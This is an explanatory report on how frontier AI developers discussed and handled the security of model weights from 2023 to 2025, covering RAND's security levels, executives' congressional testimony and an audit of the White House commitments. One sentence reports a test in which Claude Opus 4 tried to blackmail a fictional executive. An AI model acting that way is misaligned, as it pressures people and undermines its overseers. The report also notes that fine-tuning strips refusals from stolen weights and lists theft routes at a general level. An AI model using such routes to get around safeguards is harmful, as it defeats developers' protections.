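# What frontier AI developers said and did about securing their models, 2023 to 2025

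## What are model weights, and why would a developer guard them?

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Developers store them in files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model without paying to train it. From mid-2023, several frontier developers, companies whose models are among the most capable of the day, argued publicly that these files need protection from theft, including by foreign governments.

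OpenAI makes ChatGPT and has Microsoft as its technology partner. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Anthropic had only about 300 staff in late 2023, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. Google trains the Gemini models. Meta, which owns Facebook, trains the Llama models and lets anyone download many of them.

### From training run to file

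A language model is a very large calculation. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), applies many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for every token that might come next. The weights are the numbers the model multiplies by. Before training, both the weights and the output are close to random.

During training, the developer's computers feed text to the model, compare its prediction of the next token with the actual one, and calculate whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have improved the prediction. They adjust all the weights slightly in the better direction and repeat the process with the next batch of text. OpenAI's GPT-4 is rumoured to have been trained on more than ten terabytes of text. Later rounds use examples and ratings of good answers to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse some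 requests, after which the developer saves the weights.

Training produces a model's weights, which are stored in a file or series of files that runs to terabytes for the largest models. The weights embody the algorithms, selected data and computing power used to train the model.

### What a thief gains

The most obvious gain from stealing a model's weights is money. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) for the nonprofit research organisation RAND, calls the weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so the money spent training GPT-4 would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. (RAND converts the running cost to $0.0065 per word, but the figure should be per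 thousand words.) These figures date from 2024 or earlier and exclude salaries and infrastructure.

Stealing a model's weights also lets the thief get around the developer's limits on its use. Companies monitor the requests that customers send to their models and train the models to refuse some of them. Sella Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, explained why neither safeguard works after a theft in a podcast interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The monitoring runs on the company's servers, which the thief no longer uses, and a short extra round of training, known as fine-tuning, can remove the refusals.

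The developer can close a customer's account or withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, but it cannot shut off a stolen copy on someone else's machines. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, Meta's original Llama, and arguably a second, from the French developer Mistral in January 2024.

Stolen weights have limited value. The thief needs suitable hardware, some skill in machine learning, and knowledge of the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into), though the weights themselves may reveal part of that. Nevo considers these requirements minor compared with the cost of training. A stolen model also becomes outdated, since better ones appear within months. This makes theft less useful to a country competing to lead in AI, though Nevo thinks it might still save the thief years. It does much less to reduce the danger that somebody will use the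 model to do something terrible, because a model that can help with an atrocity can still do so after a better one is released.

Some researchers doubt that leaked weights are so dangerous. In late 2023 VentureBeat reported on a Stanford policy brief in which Rishi Bommasani, Arvind Narayanan and others asked how much risk open weights add beyond closed models and older technology, and found the evidence of added risk "quite limited". William Falcon, the chief executive of Lightning AI, told the same outlet that it was "too late" to worry about leaks, since capable weights were already free to download. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, granted that the open models of the day did not pose the risks that concerned him most. Both sides can be right, because the safety case for guarding weights, unlike the commercial case, applies only to a model that can do harm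 that public models cannot. RAND's study accordingly leaves out openly released models.

### Why the files cannot go into a vault

Model weights are much harder to protect than some other digital secrets that are just as valuable. OpenAI's post *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (3 May 2024) compares weights with two such secrets. A root certificate authority holds a master key that browsers ultimately rely on to check that a website is genuine. Its operators can keep that key permanently offline, split it so that several people must combine their pieces to use it, and store it in special hardware under guard. The owner of a cryptocurrency fortune can likewise keep the keys in a "cold wallet" with no internet connection.

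Weights are of little use offline. When someone asks ChatGPT a question, the request has to reach a machine with the weights loaded. Researchers developing the next model also need weights on their own computing clusters. An attacker can target any of these machines, or the passwords and keys that give access to them.

Encryption solves only part of the problem, because the company must decrypt the weights to use them. Certain chips can protect a small secret even during use, for example by signing a message with a key that never leaves the chip. But OpenAI points out that such chips perform only a narrow set of operations. Generating a chatbot's answer takes far more calculations than signing a message, and the weights are so much larger than a key that they fill many processors. Confidential computing, hardware that keeps data encrypted or isolated during processing, might protect weights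 in use, but in 2024 the first versions for AI chips were only just coming to market.

The size of the weights helps the defender. Copying one terabyte at 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours, which gives a security team time to notice. Few people who work with the weights need to read the whole file, so a developer can instead give them access through software that passes questions in and answers out. The architecture is harder to protect because an engineer can memorize it. RAND chose to study weights partly because it thought security teams could make progress on protecting them.

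### Who would steal, and what else they might take

Criminals mostly want money and often choose the easiest target, so a company with well-run ordinary defences can hope that most of them will attack someone else.

Insiders are a different problem because they already have access. An insider threat may be a disgruntled employee or one who has been bribed or blackmailed. Nevo gave the example of a chief executive who has 50 employees with full access to the weights and is 98 per cent sure of each one. The chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 per cent. The 98 per cent figure is illustrative, and the calculation assumes that each person's decision is independent of the others, but it shows why security specialists care so much about how many people have access.

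States have more money, patience and legal power than any criminal gang. Nevo cites the SolarWinds operation, which investigators attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers hid a back door in a software supplier's updates, which 18,000 organisations installed. They then chose more than 200 of those organisations to exploit, and had undetected access for about 14 months. States can also stockpile zero-days, which are software flaws that the vendor does not yet know about. Nevo said Chinese rules require researchers and companies with any presence in the country to report the flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its own hackers. States can recruit insiders too, so an employee who copies the weights may be working for an intelligence service.

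Research secrets, the methods a developer uses to make its models better or cheaper, are also worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up report on the subject, cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Stolen weights give a thief one working model at once, while a stolen method may improve every model the thief goes on to build, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Methods are also harder to guard, because they are scattered through code, documents and people's memories, and some are simple enough to explain in a casual conversation.

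User data, such as customers' conversations with a chatbot, is also separate. Its theft harms the customers first and doesn't give a rival a model to run. A developer can lose any one of these and keep the others, so an outsider learns little from a company's statement that it takes "security" seriously without knowing which of them the company means.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND announced *Securing AI Model Weights* in its newsletter of 30 May 2024, *One Way to Make AI More Secure*. The study became the common standard for judging weight security. The team interviewed 32 experts (the conclusion gives 31, but the breakdown by profession adds up to 32). Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight in senior security posts, and the team thanks Clinton, among others. The findings therefore draw on inside knowledge, but they are not wholly independent of the industry.

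Nevo and colleagues listed 38 routes by which an attacker could get closer to the weights, sorted into nine categories. An interim version from late 2023 had about 40. The routes include password guessing, bribery, a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, and a military takeover of the site. The team found real-world cases for the great majority of the routes, and warns that one open route is usually enough to defeat a company's security. Experts then scored how feasible each route is for five classes of attacker. According to the summary, about a dozen routes are open to states but probably not to anyone else, while the chapter with the scores has eight.

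RAND defines each security level, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker a system at that level should withstand. The headcounts and budgets below are RAND's rough upper bounds for a single operation.

| Level | Attacker | Size of the operation | Some measures in RAND's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights on servers only, outside security reviews |
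| SL3 | Crime syndicates; insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access | Insider-threat programme, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, four layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion | Weights on a fully isolated network except in production use, eight layers |

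RAND puts insiders and crime syndicates at the same level because a robust defence against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. A company at SL2 may therefore be well defended against outsiders but still vulnerable to its own staff. The step from SL4 to SL5 is the largest in absolute terms, with the attacking team growing from 100 people to 1,000 and its budget from $10 million to $1 billion. RAND judged that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024, and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

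Short of that, Nevo and colleagues recommended eight urgent steps:

- a security plan built around theft of the weights
- fewer copies, all on monitored systems
- fewer people with access
- interfaces that resist copying
- insider-threat programmes
- several layers of defence, in case one fails
- outside teams that attack the company's systems as a real thief would
- confidential computing

They judged most of these feasible within about a year if developers made them a priority, and added that frontier developers had not yet fully implemented them. That last point names no company, but it is probably the most revealing one in the study for comparing the companies' words with their conduct. To protect against the strongest states, the study suggested starting early on physical limits on bandwidth, special hardware for running models, and isolated networks for research, since the work might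 take five years.

RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a developer must cut the access list to a few dozen people or fewer, and whether limits on the flow of data out of a system do more good than harm. RAND did not intend the levels as a formal standard, and it left open which level any given model needs.

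### The record before mid-2023

Frontier developers said very little in public about weight theft before the middle of 2023. The Llama leak happened in March of that year, and four months later Meta itself published the weights of the next version, Llama 2. Anthropic and OpenAI published policies tying safety requirements to a model's capabilities in September and December 2023, respectively. In May 2024, RAND still found no concrete plans for security measures in frameworks of this kind. It also noted that discussions of commercial companies often didn't mention state attackers.

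## What did executives tell legislators and the press about model theft?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law on 16 May 2023. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) records that Richard Blumenthal, its chair, opened by talking about the exploitation of personal data, disinformation and inequality. Altman's best-known request that day was for a federal agency to license the most capable models. A licence could include conditions on lab security, but its main purpose would be to control who may build and release such models.

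Ten weeks later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the same subcommittee that thieves might take one.

### Amodei's request in July 2023

The *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023) is mostly about misuse, especially in biology. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether a chatbot could supply the steps for making a biological weapon that are not available on Google or in textbooks. Models at the time supplied some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would supply all of them within two to three years.

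Anthropic had responded by training Claude to refuse such questions and by building systems to catch users who asked them. But a developer can apply these safeguards only to the copy of a model it controls. Amodei listed three ways "bad actors" could get a model without them: train one from scratch, adapt an openly released one, or steal one from a company's servers.

He described trained models as part of a supply chain that starts with the machines for making chips, and warned that models were open to "export" (his quotation marks) through cybertheft or uncontrolled release. He wrote that frontier developers should have to comply with "stringent cybersecurity standards" in how they store their models, a requirement that would have covered his own company. He didn't say what the standards should contain or who should enforce them, though he did suggest that the National Institute of Standards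 and Technology (NIST) oversee the testing of models.

Amodei wrote only one sentence about Anthropic's own defences, saying that the company had shared its views on good security practice with the government and other developers and was "moving to implement" the practices itself. So Anthropic had not finished the work in July 2023. Senators could not tell from this which practices were missing or when Anthropic would adopt them, although an Anthropic post from the same month described some of them.

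The written testimony mentions adversaries, the balance of power between nations and the American lead in AI, but never China. Amodei argued that a secure supply chain would give the country "breathing room" to impose strict rules on its own companies without losing that lead. He made nearly the same argument in 2025, that time naming China.

Company representatives also took part in the AI Insight Forums that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, convened in the autumn of 2023. The sessions were private, so it is hard to know how far senators pressed anyone on protecting model weights.

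### What Anthropic's security chief told VentureBeat

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, told VentureBeat in December 2023 that he probably spent almost half of his time thinking about how to protect "that one file", meaning Claude's weights, and that the company put more security resources into it than into anything else. Clinton was one of three senior leaders who reported to Amodei, and his small team handled everything from data security to the physical security of the company's premises.

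This is good evidence that Anthropic treated the weights as its top security priority, but weak evidence that they were safe. Clinton gave no budget or headcount for the work, so the team may have been too small to protect the weights even if it spent more effort on them than on anything else.

Clinton named opportunistic criminals, terrorist groups and well-funded state operations as threats, a range that runs from SL2 to SL5 on RAND's scale. He did not tell VentureBeat which of these attackers Anthropic could stop. He said the company worried more about dangerous technology spreading than about losing valuable intellectual property.

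"There are no AI security experts," he said, so Anthropic looked for excellent security engineers who were willing to learn. New chips and computing clusters arrived every month, he said, and each could make last month's understanding of the system obsolete. His team also had to keep the weights from leaking without slowing down researchers who wanted to publish and move on. He expected attackers to find software flaws much faster within a year or two, so companies used to installing security fixes on a regular schedule would have to install them daily. Anthropic was already using Claude to build defensive tools.

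VentureBeat took OpenAI's position from a blog post the company published in October 2023, ahead of the British government's AI safety summit. OpenAI wrote that it was continuing to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insider threats, and that it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models to anyone except Microsoft. Other companies could use the most capable models only by sending requests to OpenAI's servers.

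The statement about Microsoft is more useful than Clinton's estimate of his time, because evidence that a third party had the weights would disprove it. Outsiders can learn from it who has the weights, but not how well either company guards them. Since both companies have the weights, a thief who failed to steal them from OpenAI could try Microsoft.

RAND's Sella Nevo told VentureBeat that the industry was "not on track" to protect model weights against the attackers who would want them in a few years, even though he had met many capable people working on the problem inside and outside the developers.

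### Amodei names China

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones and anyone could download. Amodei discussed it the next month with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. He said he did not want China to get a very powerful model, whether by theft or through open release, but neither route worried him if the model was not that powerful.

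Amodei argued for restricting chip exports on the grounds that a lead would give American developers time to work on safety. If they were two years ahead of Chinese developers, they could spend six months making their models safe and still be in front. If the two sides were level, each would have strong economic and military reasons to keep going, and neither could spare the six months. The argument also applies to theft, since a thief who copies the leading model closes the gap at once, at least until the next model appears.

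Amodei told ChinaTalk that he had long thought it very important to keep the US ahead of China, but was only now talking about it. His 2023 testimony supports this account fairly well, because it includes the idea of a protective lead without naming China.

ChinaTalk also asked Amodei about distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of someone else's. The developer can do this without the weights or a break-in by opening an account and asking the model a great many questions, although this violates the terms of service. DeepSeek had reportedly done this to OpenAI. Amodei said he had not looked closely at the evidence and couldn't judge it.

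Amodei suggested that a developer might detect distillation by generating a large amount of text from both models, looking for shared mannerisms, and turning the comparison into a statistical test. People could sometimes already spot these mannerisms by eye. A developer can also monitor accounts for suspicious use, and Amodei noted that some companies hide their models' step-by-step reasoning from users. These measures protect a model's outputs, but they would not protect weights stored on a compromised server.

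### "A few lines of code"

On 10 March 2025, Amodei raised theft in two ways while speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank in New York.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei explained Anthropic's AI safety levels, which are danger thresholds modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. A model reaches the third level, ASL-3, when it could let an unskilled person do things, with biological weapons for example, that would otherwise take a doctorate in virology. Amodei estimated that tens of thousands of people had such abilities, and thought that an unprotected model could raise the number to tens of millions. At ASL-3, he said, Anthropic would have to make the model refuse the dangerous requests and add enough security that "the models won't be stolen".

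He thought Anthropic might reach that level during 2025, which gave outsiders a forecast they could check. The company did apply its ASL-3 security standard for the first time that May. But no security team can guarantee that a model "won't be stolen," and RAND had judged only a year earlier that nobody could yet withstand attacks by the most capable states.

Amodei said that China was known for "large-scale industrial espionage" and that AI companies such as Anthropic were almost certainly targets. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Anthropic asks the US government to protect American AI companies*, which credits TechCrunch, he said that some algorithmic secrets were worth $100 million and amounted to a few lines of code. He was sure that people were trying to steal them and thought that they might be succeeding.

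Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies* reported the last point more strongly, as an assumption that spies had already obtained sensitive information. The quoted words support only a suspicion. A chief executive's suspicion deserves some weight because he can see internal reports that outsiders can't, but he was also making a request of the government, and he did not announce a breach.

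The secrets Amodei described are research methods, which are harder to guard than weights. An egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a network, can't stop an employee who has memorized a few lines. Protecting such secrets depends mostly on whom the company hires, who gets to see which project, and what employees talk about outside work.

Amodei asked the government to intervene. Outlook Business' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Warns of Chinese Espionage Threats* lists measures including tighter export controls on AI chips and closer work between the government and AI developers to secure their facilities. Securing facilities addresses espionage directly, while chip controls only limit what a thief can do with a stolen method.

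### Congress asks about China

Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025, his first appearance in Congress in two years. Fortune (2025) described the lawmakers as largely friendly and deferential. The hearing was about beating China in AI, and Altman stressed that ill-considered regulation should not slow American developers.

In his opening statement, the chairman, Ted Cruz, discussed model weights as something for American companies to sell. In the transcript published by Tech Policy Press, he attacked a late Biden administration rule on exports of chips and weights, which he said would have crippled American companies' ability to sell AI to the world. The rule could also have led to a discussion of theft, since both subjects concern who obtains the weights, but Cruz focused on lost sales.

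Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and its head of policy, testified on 25 June 2025 to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. His written *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025) recommends stronger export controls on chips, more federal capacity to test models, and faster adoption of AI by government agencies. In an addendum, Clark says Congress should keep adversaries from acquiring advanced models by placing "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights", but he does not specify which weights.

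An export restriction limits whom a company may send its model weights to, but it doesn't stop a hacker from copying them. Such a rule could also require whoever holds the weights to protect them, though Clark didn't ask for that. He used "export" in its ordinary legal sense, whereas Amodei had used it in 2023 as a figure of speech for theft and asked for security standards to prevent it.

Clark also did not describe Anthropic's defences. He told the committee at some length about Claude Opus 4, particularly about an experiment in which the model tried to blackmail a fictional executive. But he did not mention that it was the first model Anthropic had placed under the ASL-3 security standard, a month earlier.

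The transcript of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's hearing, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), shows that nobody asked him. Ashley Hinson, a Republican from Iowa, did ask Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, what the biggest espionage or "model leakage" threats to American developers were. Beall named two problems that may be serious but don't involve theft from a developer. He said Chinese companies could rent restricted chips through cloud services and could download powerful models that American companies had chosen to publish.

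Clark came closest to the subject in two other answers. He wanted a federal law that would include ways to "harden the safety and security of AI companies". He also argued for building data centres and power plants in the United States, because the most powerful systems would become sensitive enough to need "the full U.S. security umbrella". He did not explain what either phrase would require of Anthropic. When a member asked for the most important thing the country was failing to do, Clark chose electricity, then added computing power and government capacity to set standards and assure the technology's safety and security.

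In September Clark sent the committee written answers to further questions. Haley Stevens, a Democrat from Michigan, had noted his support for controls on chips and model weights and asked which loopholes most needed closing. Clark replied in *Questions for the Record* (2025) with several paragraphs about chips. He objected to a decision to license sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, cited an alleged $390 million scheme to move servers to DeepSeek through Singapore, and backed a budget of $303 million for the agency that enforces export controls. He did not mention weights in that reply, and he mentioned them once across his prepared testimony, his answers at the hearing and these written answers.

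Tarun Chhabra, also of Anthropic, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 2 December 2025 that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap (Chhabra 2025). He offered one checkable fact about Anthropic's conduct, which was that since September it had refused to serve companies anywhere in the world that were majority-owned by entities headquartered in China or other restricted regions. Limiting who can be a customer could make distillation harder, but it wouldn't hinder an intruder.

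### How far the emphasis moved

Amodei did not mention China by name in his 2023 testimony, but by 2025 it was the potential thief he talked about most. This was not a complete shift from fearing criminals to fearing China. Clinton was already naming state operations in 2023, and Amodei's "bad actors" could have been anyone. In 2025 Amodei still justified ASL-3 security by the risk of unskilled people making weapons. Some of the change reflects the audience. Any witness before a House committee set up to study the Chinese Communist Party will talk about China, and after DeepSeek's success, witnesses before most other committees would too.

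The change in what Anthropic asked of Congress seems more significant. In 2023, Amodei wanted lawmakers to impose security standards on frontier developers, including Anthropic. In 2025, Clark and Chhabra focused mostly on denying chips to Chinese companies, which would burden Anthropic much less. Anthropic had not necessarily lost interest in lab security, which it had also raised in its March 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan. But its testimony included less about guarding models in 2025 than in 2023, even though the models had become much more worth stealing.

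By early 2026 developers were giving more public attention to distillation. A company can lose something of value this way through customer requests, even if its weights are perfectly secure. Mahmood (2026), testifying to the same House committee for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, cited posts on the subject that Google and Anthropic had each published that February.

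## What did the companies promise the White House in 2023, and did they keep it?

On 21 July 2023, four days before Amodei's testimony to the Senate, Anthropic and six other companies promised the Biden administration that they would protect their model weights. This was the third of eight voluntary commitments on AI, and nine more companies later made essentially the same commitments. It is mostly unknown whether the companies kept the promise on weights. By the end of 2024, the White House had created no mechanism to check. Five of the sixteen companies had published evidence of keeping some part of the promise, but none had published evidence of keeping all of it.

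### The third commitment

The companies were making their commitments "immediately", according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The third one covers weights that are proprietary or unreleased. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, reproduce much of its wording, which contains three duties:

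- store and work with the weights in an "appropriately secure environment"
- run a "robust insider threat detection program", consistent with the protection of the company's most valuable trade secrets
- limit access to the weights to people "whose job function requires it"

RAND's study recommended versions of the last two items ten months later, so the list was sensible, but it left a lot of room for interpretation. "Appropriately secure" doesn't specify an attacker, so a company that could stop amateurs and a company that could stop most state hackers might both claim to comply. The insider programme only has to match how well the company protects its other secrets, so a company that is careless with those can comply by doing little. The rule on access sets no maximum number of people, so if 500 need the weights for their jobs, all 500 may have them. If the company can be 98 per cent confident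 in each person, an illustrative figure from Sella Nevo, the chance that none of the 500 leaks is about one in 24,000.

The companies agreed to treat model weights as core intellectual property and to release them "only when intended". *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, which Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien wrote for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that the announcement did not explain how a company should decide to release them. Meta could therefore sign while continuing to give its models away. The seven signatories disagreed about open release, and the announcement did not address the disagreement.

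Officials in Washington were already concerned that foreign governments might steal AI models, and they named China in public before Amodei did. Ee and O'Brien mention warnings from Paul Nakasone, then head of the National Security Agency, and Nathaniel Fick, the ambassador for cyberspace, that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models. Anne Neuberger, a White House adviser, said the government had already briefed the leading developers on cybersecurity.

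### Who signed, and for which models

The companies signed in three rounds:

- **July 2023:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI
- **September 2023:** Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI
- **July 2024:** Apple

The July 2023 text applied only to generative models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2. Read literally, it did not cover the models the companies were already selling when they signed, so OpenAI would not have broken its commitment if someone had stolen GPT-4's weights the following week.

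The meaning of "current" is also unclear. If it means the frontier as of July 2023, the promise would cover more and more models as the industry overtook GPT-4. If it means the frontier at any given time, the promise covers only a model that is better than every other model on the market, and most companies would rarely have one.

When the second group signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Under the July wording, a company that trailed the leaders could have trained a much better model than its last one without the commitments covering it, as long as the new model fell short of GPT-4. Under the September wording, the company's next improvement was covered, but its existing best model was not, nor was any smaller, cheaper model it built later.

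Even the wider scope suited some signatories badly. Palantir mostly sells software that runs on other companies' models. IBM, Meta, Nvidia and Stability AI had all published the weights of the flagship models that Wang and colleagues assessed. A promise to guard weights still matters for models that a company like Meta hasn't yet released or decides not to release, but such a company has much less to protect than Anthropic or OpenAI.

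### Sixteen companies and thirty indicators

Wang and colleagues at Brown, Harvard and Stanford made the most thorough attempt to check the commitments. One of them, Rishi Bommasani, also worked on the Stanford brief that doubted that open weights add danger, so not everyone behind the study was alarmed about leaks.

They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the text. Three concern weights and match the three duties above. The first required a company to show security controls that specifically protected model weights, not just general good practice in cloud security. The second required the insider programme to relate to the company's models or AI services. The third required limits on access to the weights themselves, not just to code or data.

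The team scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, for a total of 480 scores. For evidence, they read blog posts, technical reports, safety policies and similar documents, and used an AI search tool to find more. They accepted only what the companies themselves had deliberately disclosed by 31 December 2024, which ruled out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two team members independently assigned all 480 scores, and then all four members discussed the disagreements.

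The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 cells, or 75.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, which seems a little generous. About half the cells ended up as a "yes", and two people who each said "yes" at random half the time would agree on about 50 per cent of cells. The scorers therefore got roughly halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. This is plausible, and it is also a finding if two careful readers cannot tell whether a company has done what it promised.

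Companies averaged 17 per cent on weight security, the lowest of the eight commitments, compared with 52 per cent across all 30 indicators. No company earned all three points, and eleven scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two of the three points each (66.7 per cent). Anthropic earned one for security practices to protect the weights, including two-party control, and one for an insider-risk programme described in its safety policy. It was the only one of the 16 companies to disclose such a programme. It missed the third point because it discussed tools for managing access in the policy without specifically saying that they restricted access to weights.

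By contrast, OpenAI and Microsoft had both described secure environments and access controls, but neither had published evidence of an insider-threat programme that satisfied the scorers. Microsoft also had OpenAI's weights, so at the end of 2024 outsiders had no adequate account of how either company holding them watched for theft by its own staff. The scorers judged Microsoft mainly on its own flagship model, Phi-4, which is fairly small and not the model a thief at Microsoft would most want.

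Google and Amazon earned one point each. Google's was for limiting access to people with a business need for it.

The seven companies from the first round earned 8 of a possible 21 points, or 38 per cent, while the nine later signatories earned none of their possible 27. The first group had two more months before the assessment, which can't explain a gap this wide. Its companies also had the most valuable model weights and the most practice in writing about safety.

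### Why one version gives 22.9 per cent

With three indicators for each of 16 companies, there were 48 possible points. Three companies earned two points each and two earned one each, so the average was 8 out of 48, or 16.7 per cent. Wang and colleagues rounded this to 17 in the abstract of the conference version, published in October 2025.

Another version of the study gives an average of 22.9 per cent in its main text. That cannot be right if 11 companies score zero and none has full marks, because the other five could then have at most two points each, for a total of 10 out of 48, or 20.8 per cent.

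The extra points come from the appendix, where Palantir gets all three weight indicators by default because, to the scorers' knowledge, it doesn't develop frontier models. Adding those three points gives 11 out of 48, or 22.9 per cent. The summary of results counts Palantir as a zero, and evidently no one updated the appendix to match.

The 17 per cent figure is the one to use because it matches the published list of zeros. Neither treatment of Palantir makes much sense, though, since a company with no frontier weights has neither kept nor broken a promise to guard them. Excluding Palantir gives 8 out of 45, or 17.8 per cent.

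Promises that don't apply to some companies affect comparisons between the commitments much more. Signatories averaged 92 per cent on watermarking, the marking of AI-generated audio and images, largely because the scorers gave full marks to companies whose models produce neither. If they had scored the security of model weights the same way, companies with little to guard would have raised the average instead of lowering it. So the study does not show that companies took watermarking five times as seriously as preventing theft.

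The text has other errors. For example, it gives Microsoft 83.3 per cent overall, but the company's individual marks add up to 22 out of 30, or 73.3 per cent. These errors don't change the finding on weights, but they are a reason to rely on the individual marks more than the averages.

Some of those decisions are debatable too. Anthropic received a point because it "is implementing" several practices, while Meta received nothing for saying that it intended to implement insider-threat detection. Cohere said that it limited cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools to employees who needed them for their role, but the scorers refused the point because infrastructure is not the same as weights. Google received a point for a document about how it protects its production services, although the stated reason for the point doesn't mention weights either. Each cell is worth about two percentage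 points, so the average would still be low on a stricter reading (perhaps 13 or 15 per cent) or a more lenient one (perhaps 20 or so).

The best comparison for frontier developers is probably among the six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body five days after the White House announcement, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Together, the six earned 8 of 18 points, or 44 per cent. Meta was the only one with zero.

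### A zero is not an unlocked door

A zero in the study means that the team did not find enough public evidence from the company, not that the company had no security. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept its promise on weights and still scored zero.

OpenAI, for example, did not get the point for insider threats, although it had said in 2023 that it was investing in safeguards against them. The scorers' references include a 2024 article headed "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees", but press reports did not count, and OpenAI's general statement about investment did not describe a programme. OpenAI probably had some kind of insider-threat programme by then, though how good it was is a separate question.

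The points that companies did earn also call for caution, because each one rests on a company's description of itself, which nobody tested. Anthropic's 66.7 per cent shows that it had written more than Google about securing its weights, but it doesn't measure how secure either company's weights were.

There is a reasonable case for secrecy here, because a thief would benefit from knowing which behaviour triggers an alarm, which staff can reach the weights, or which defences are unfinished. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness could weaken security, but argue that since at least one company met each of the three indicators, others could presumably disclose as much without harm.

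This reply is convincing for basic facts. A thief would probably gain little from learning that a company has an insider-threat programme, because any competent thief would assume it has one. The reply is less convincing for facts that would let outsiders judge how good the programme is, such as how many people it covers and how often it catches a tester posing as a thief. Some of those facts should probably stay private, but an auditor or regulator could examine them in confidence. The White House commitments provided for neither kind of review.

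Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report publicly on what they have done, perhaps six months after making a commitment. They praise a page where Anthropic lists its voluntary commitments and the actions it has taken on each, but they don't treat the page as proof that Anthropic kept them.

A report of this kind might also help answer the harder question of whether the promise changed anything. Companies already had strong commercial reasons to protect their weights before July 2023, so even a complete list of Anthropic's controls wouldn't show which ones it built because of the promise.

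### The reviews after one year

Two news outlets looked at the commitments in the summer of 2024, around their first anniversary. Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found good evidence that companies had adopted some technical measures, such as adversarial testing and watermarking, and had spent money on safety research. She found less evidence that they were sharing information, inviting outsiders to report flaws or reporting publicly. Wang and colleagues' own results largely agree. But Heikkilä worked from brief company answers, and a company's reply to a journalist is weak evidence of how secure it is.

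*AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, called the companies' adherence "patchy". It quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses developers' safety work, as saying that most companies technically met most commitments, but often weakly. Microsoft and Meta, for instance, did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the commitments specifically mention. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which might emerge before the ability to self-copy.

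The article doesn't discuss weight security, so it doesn't show whether any company kept the third commitment. Its main example is the companies' promise to reward outsiders for finding flaws. Stein-Perlman said the language of that promise was so vague that a programme excluding many problems with the models "arguably complies". The third commitment's phrase "appropriately secure environment" is at least as open to interpretation. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy advocacy group, told Transformer that the companies had "the trappings" of responsible development without much follow-through, and that poor transparency made their compliance hard to track.

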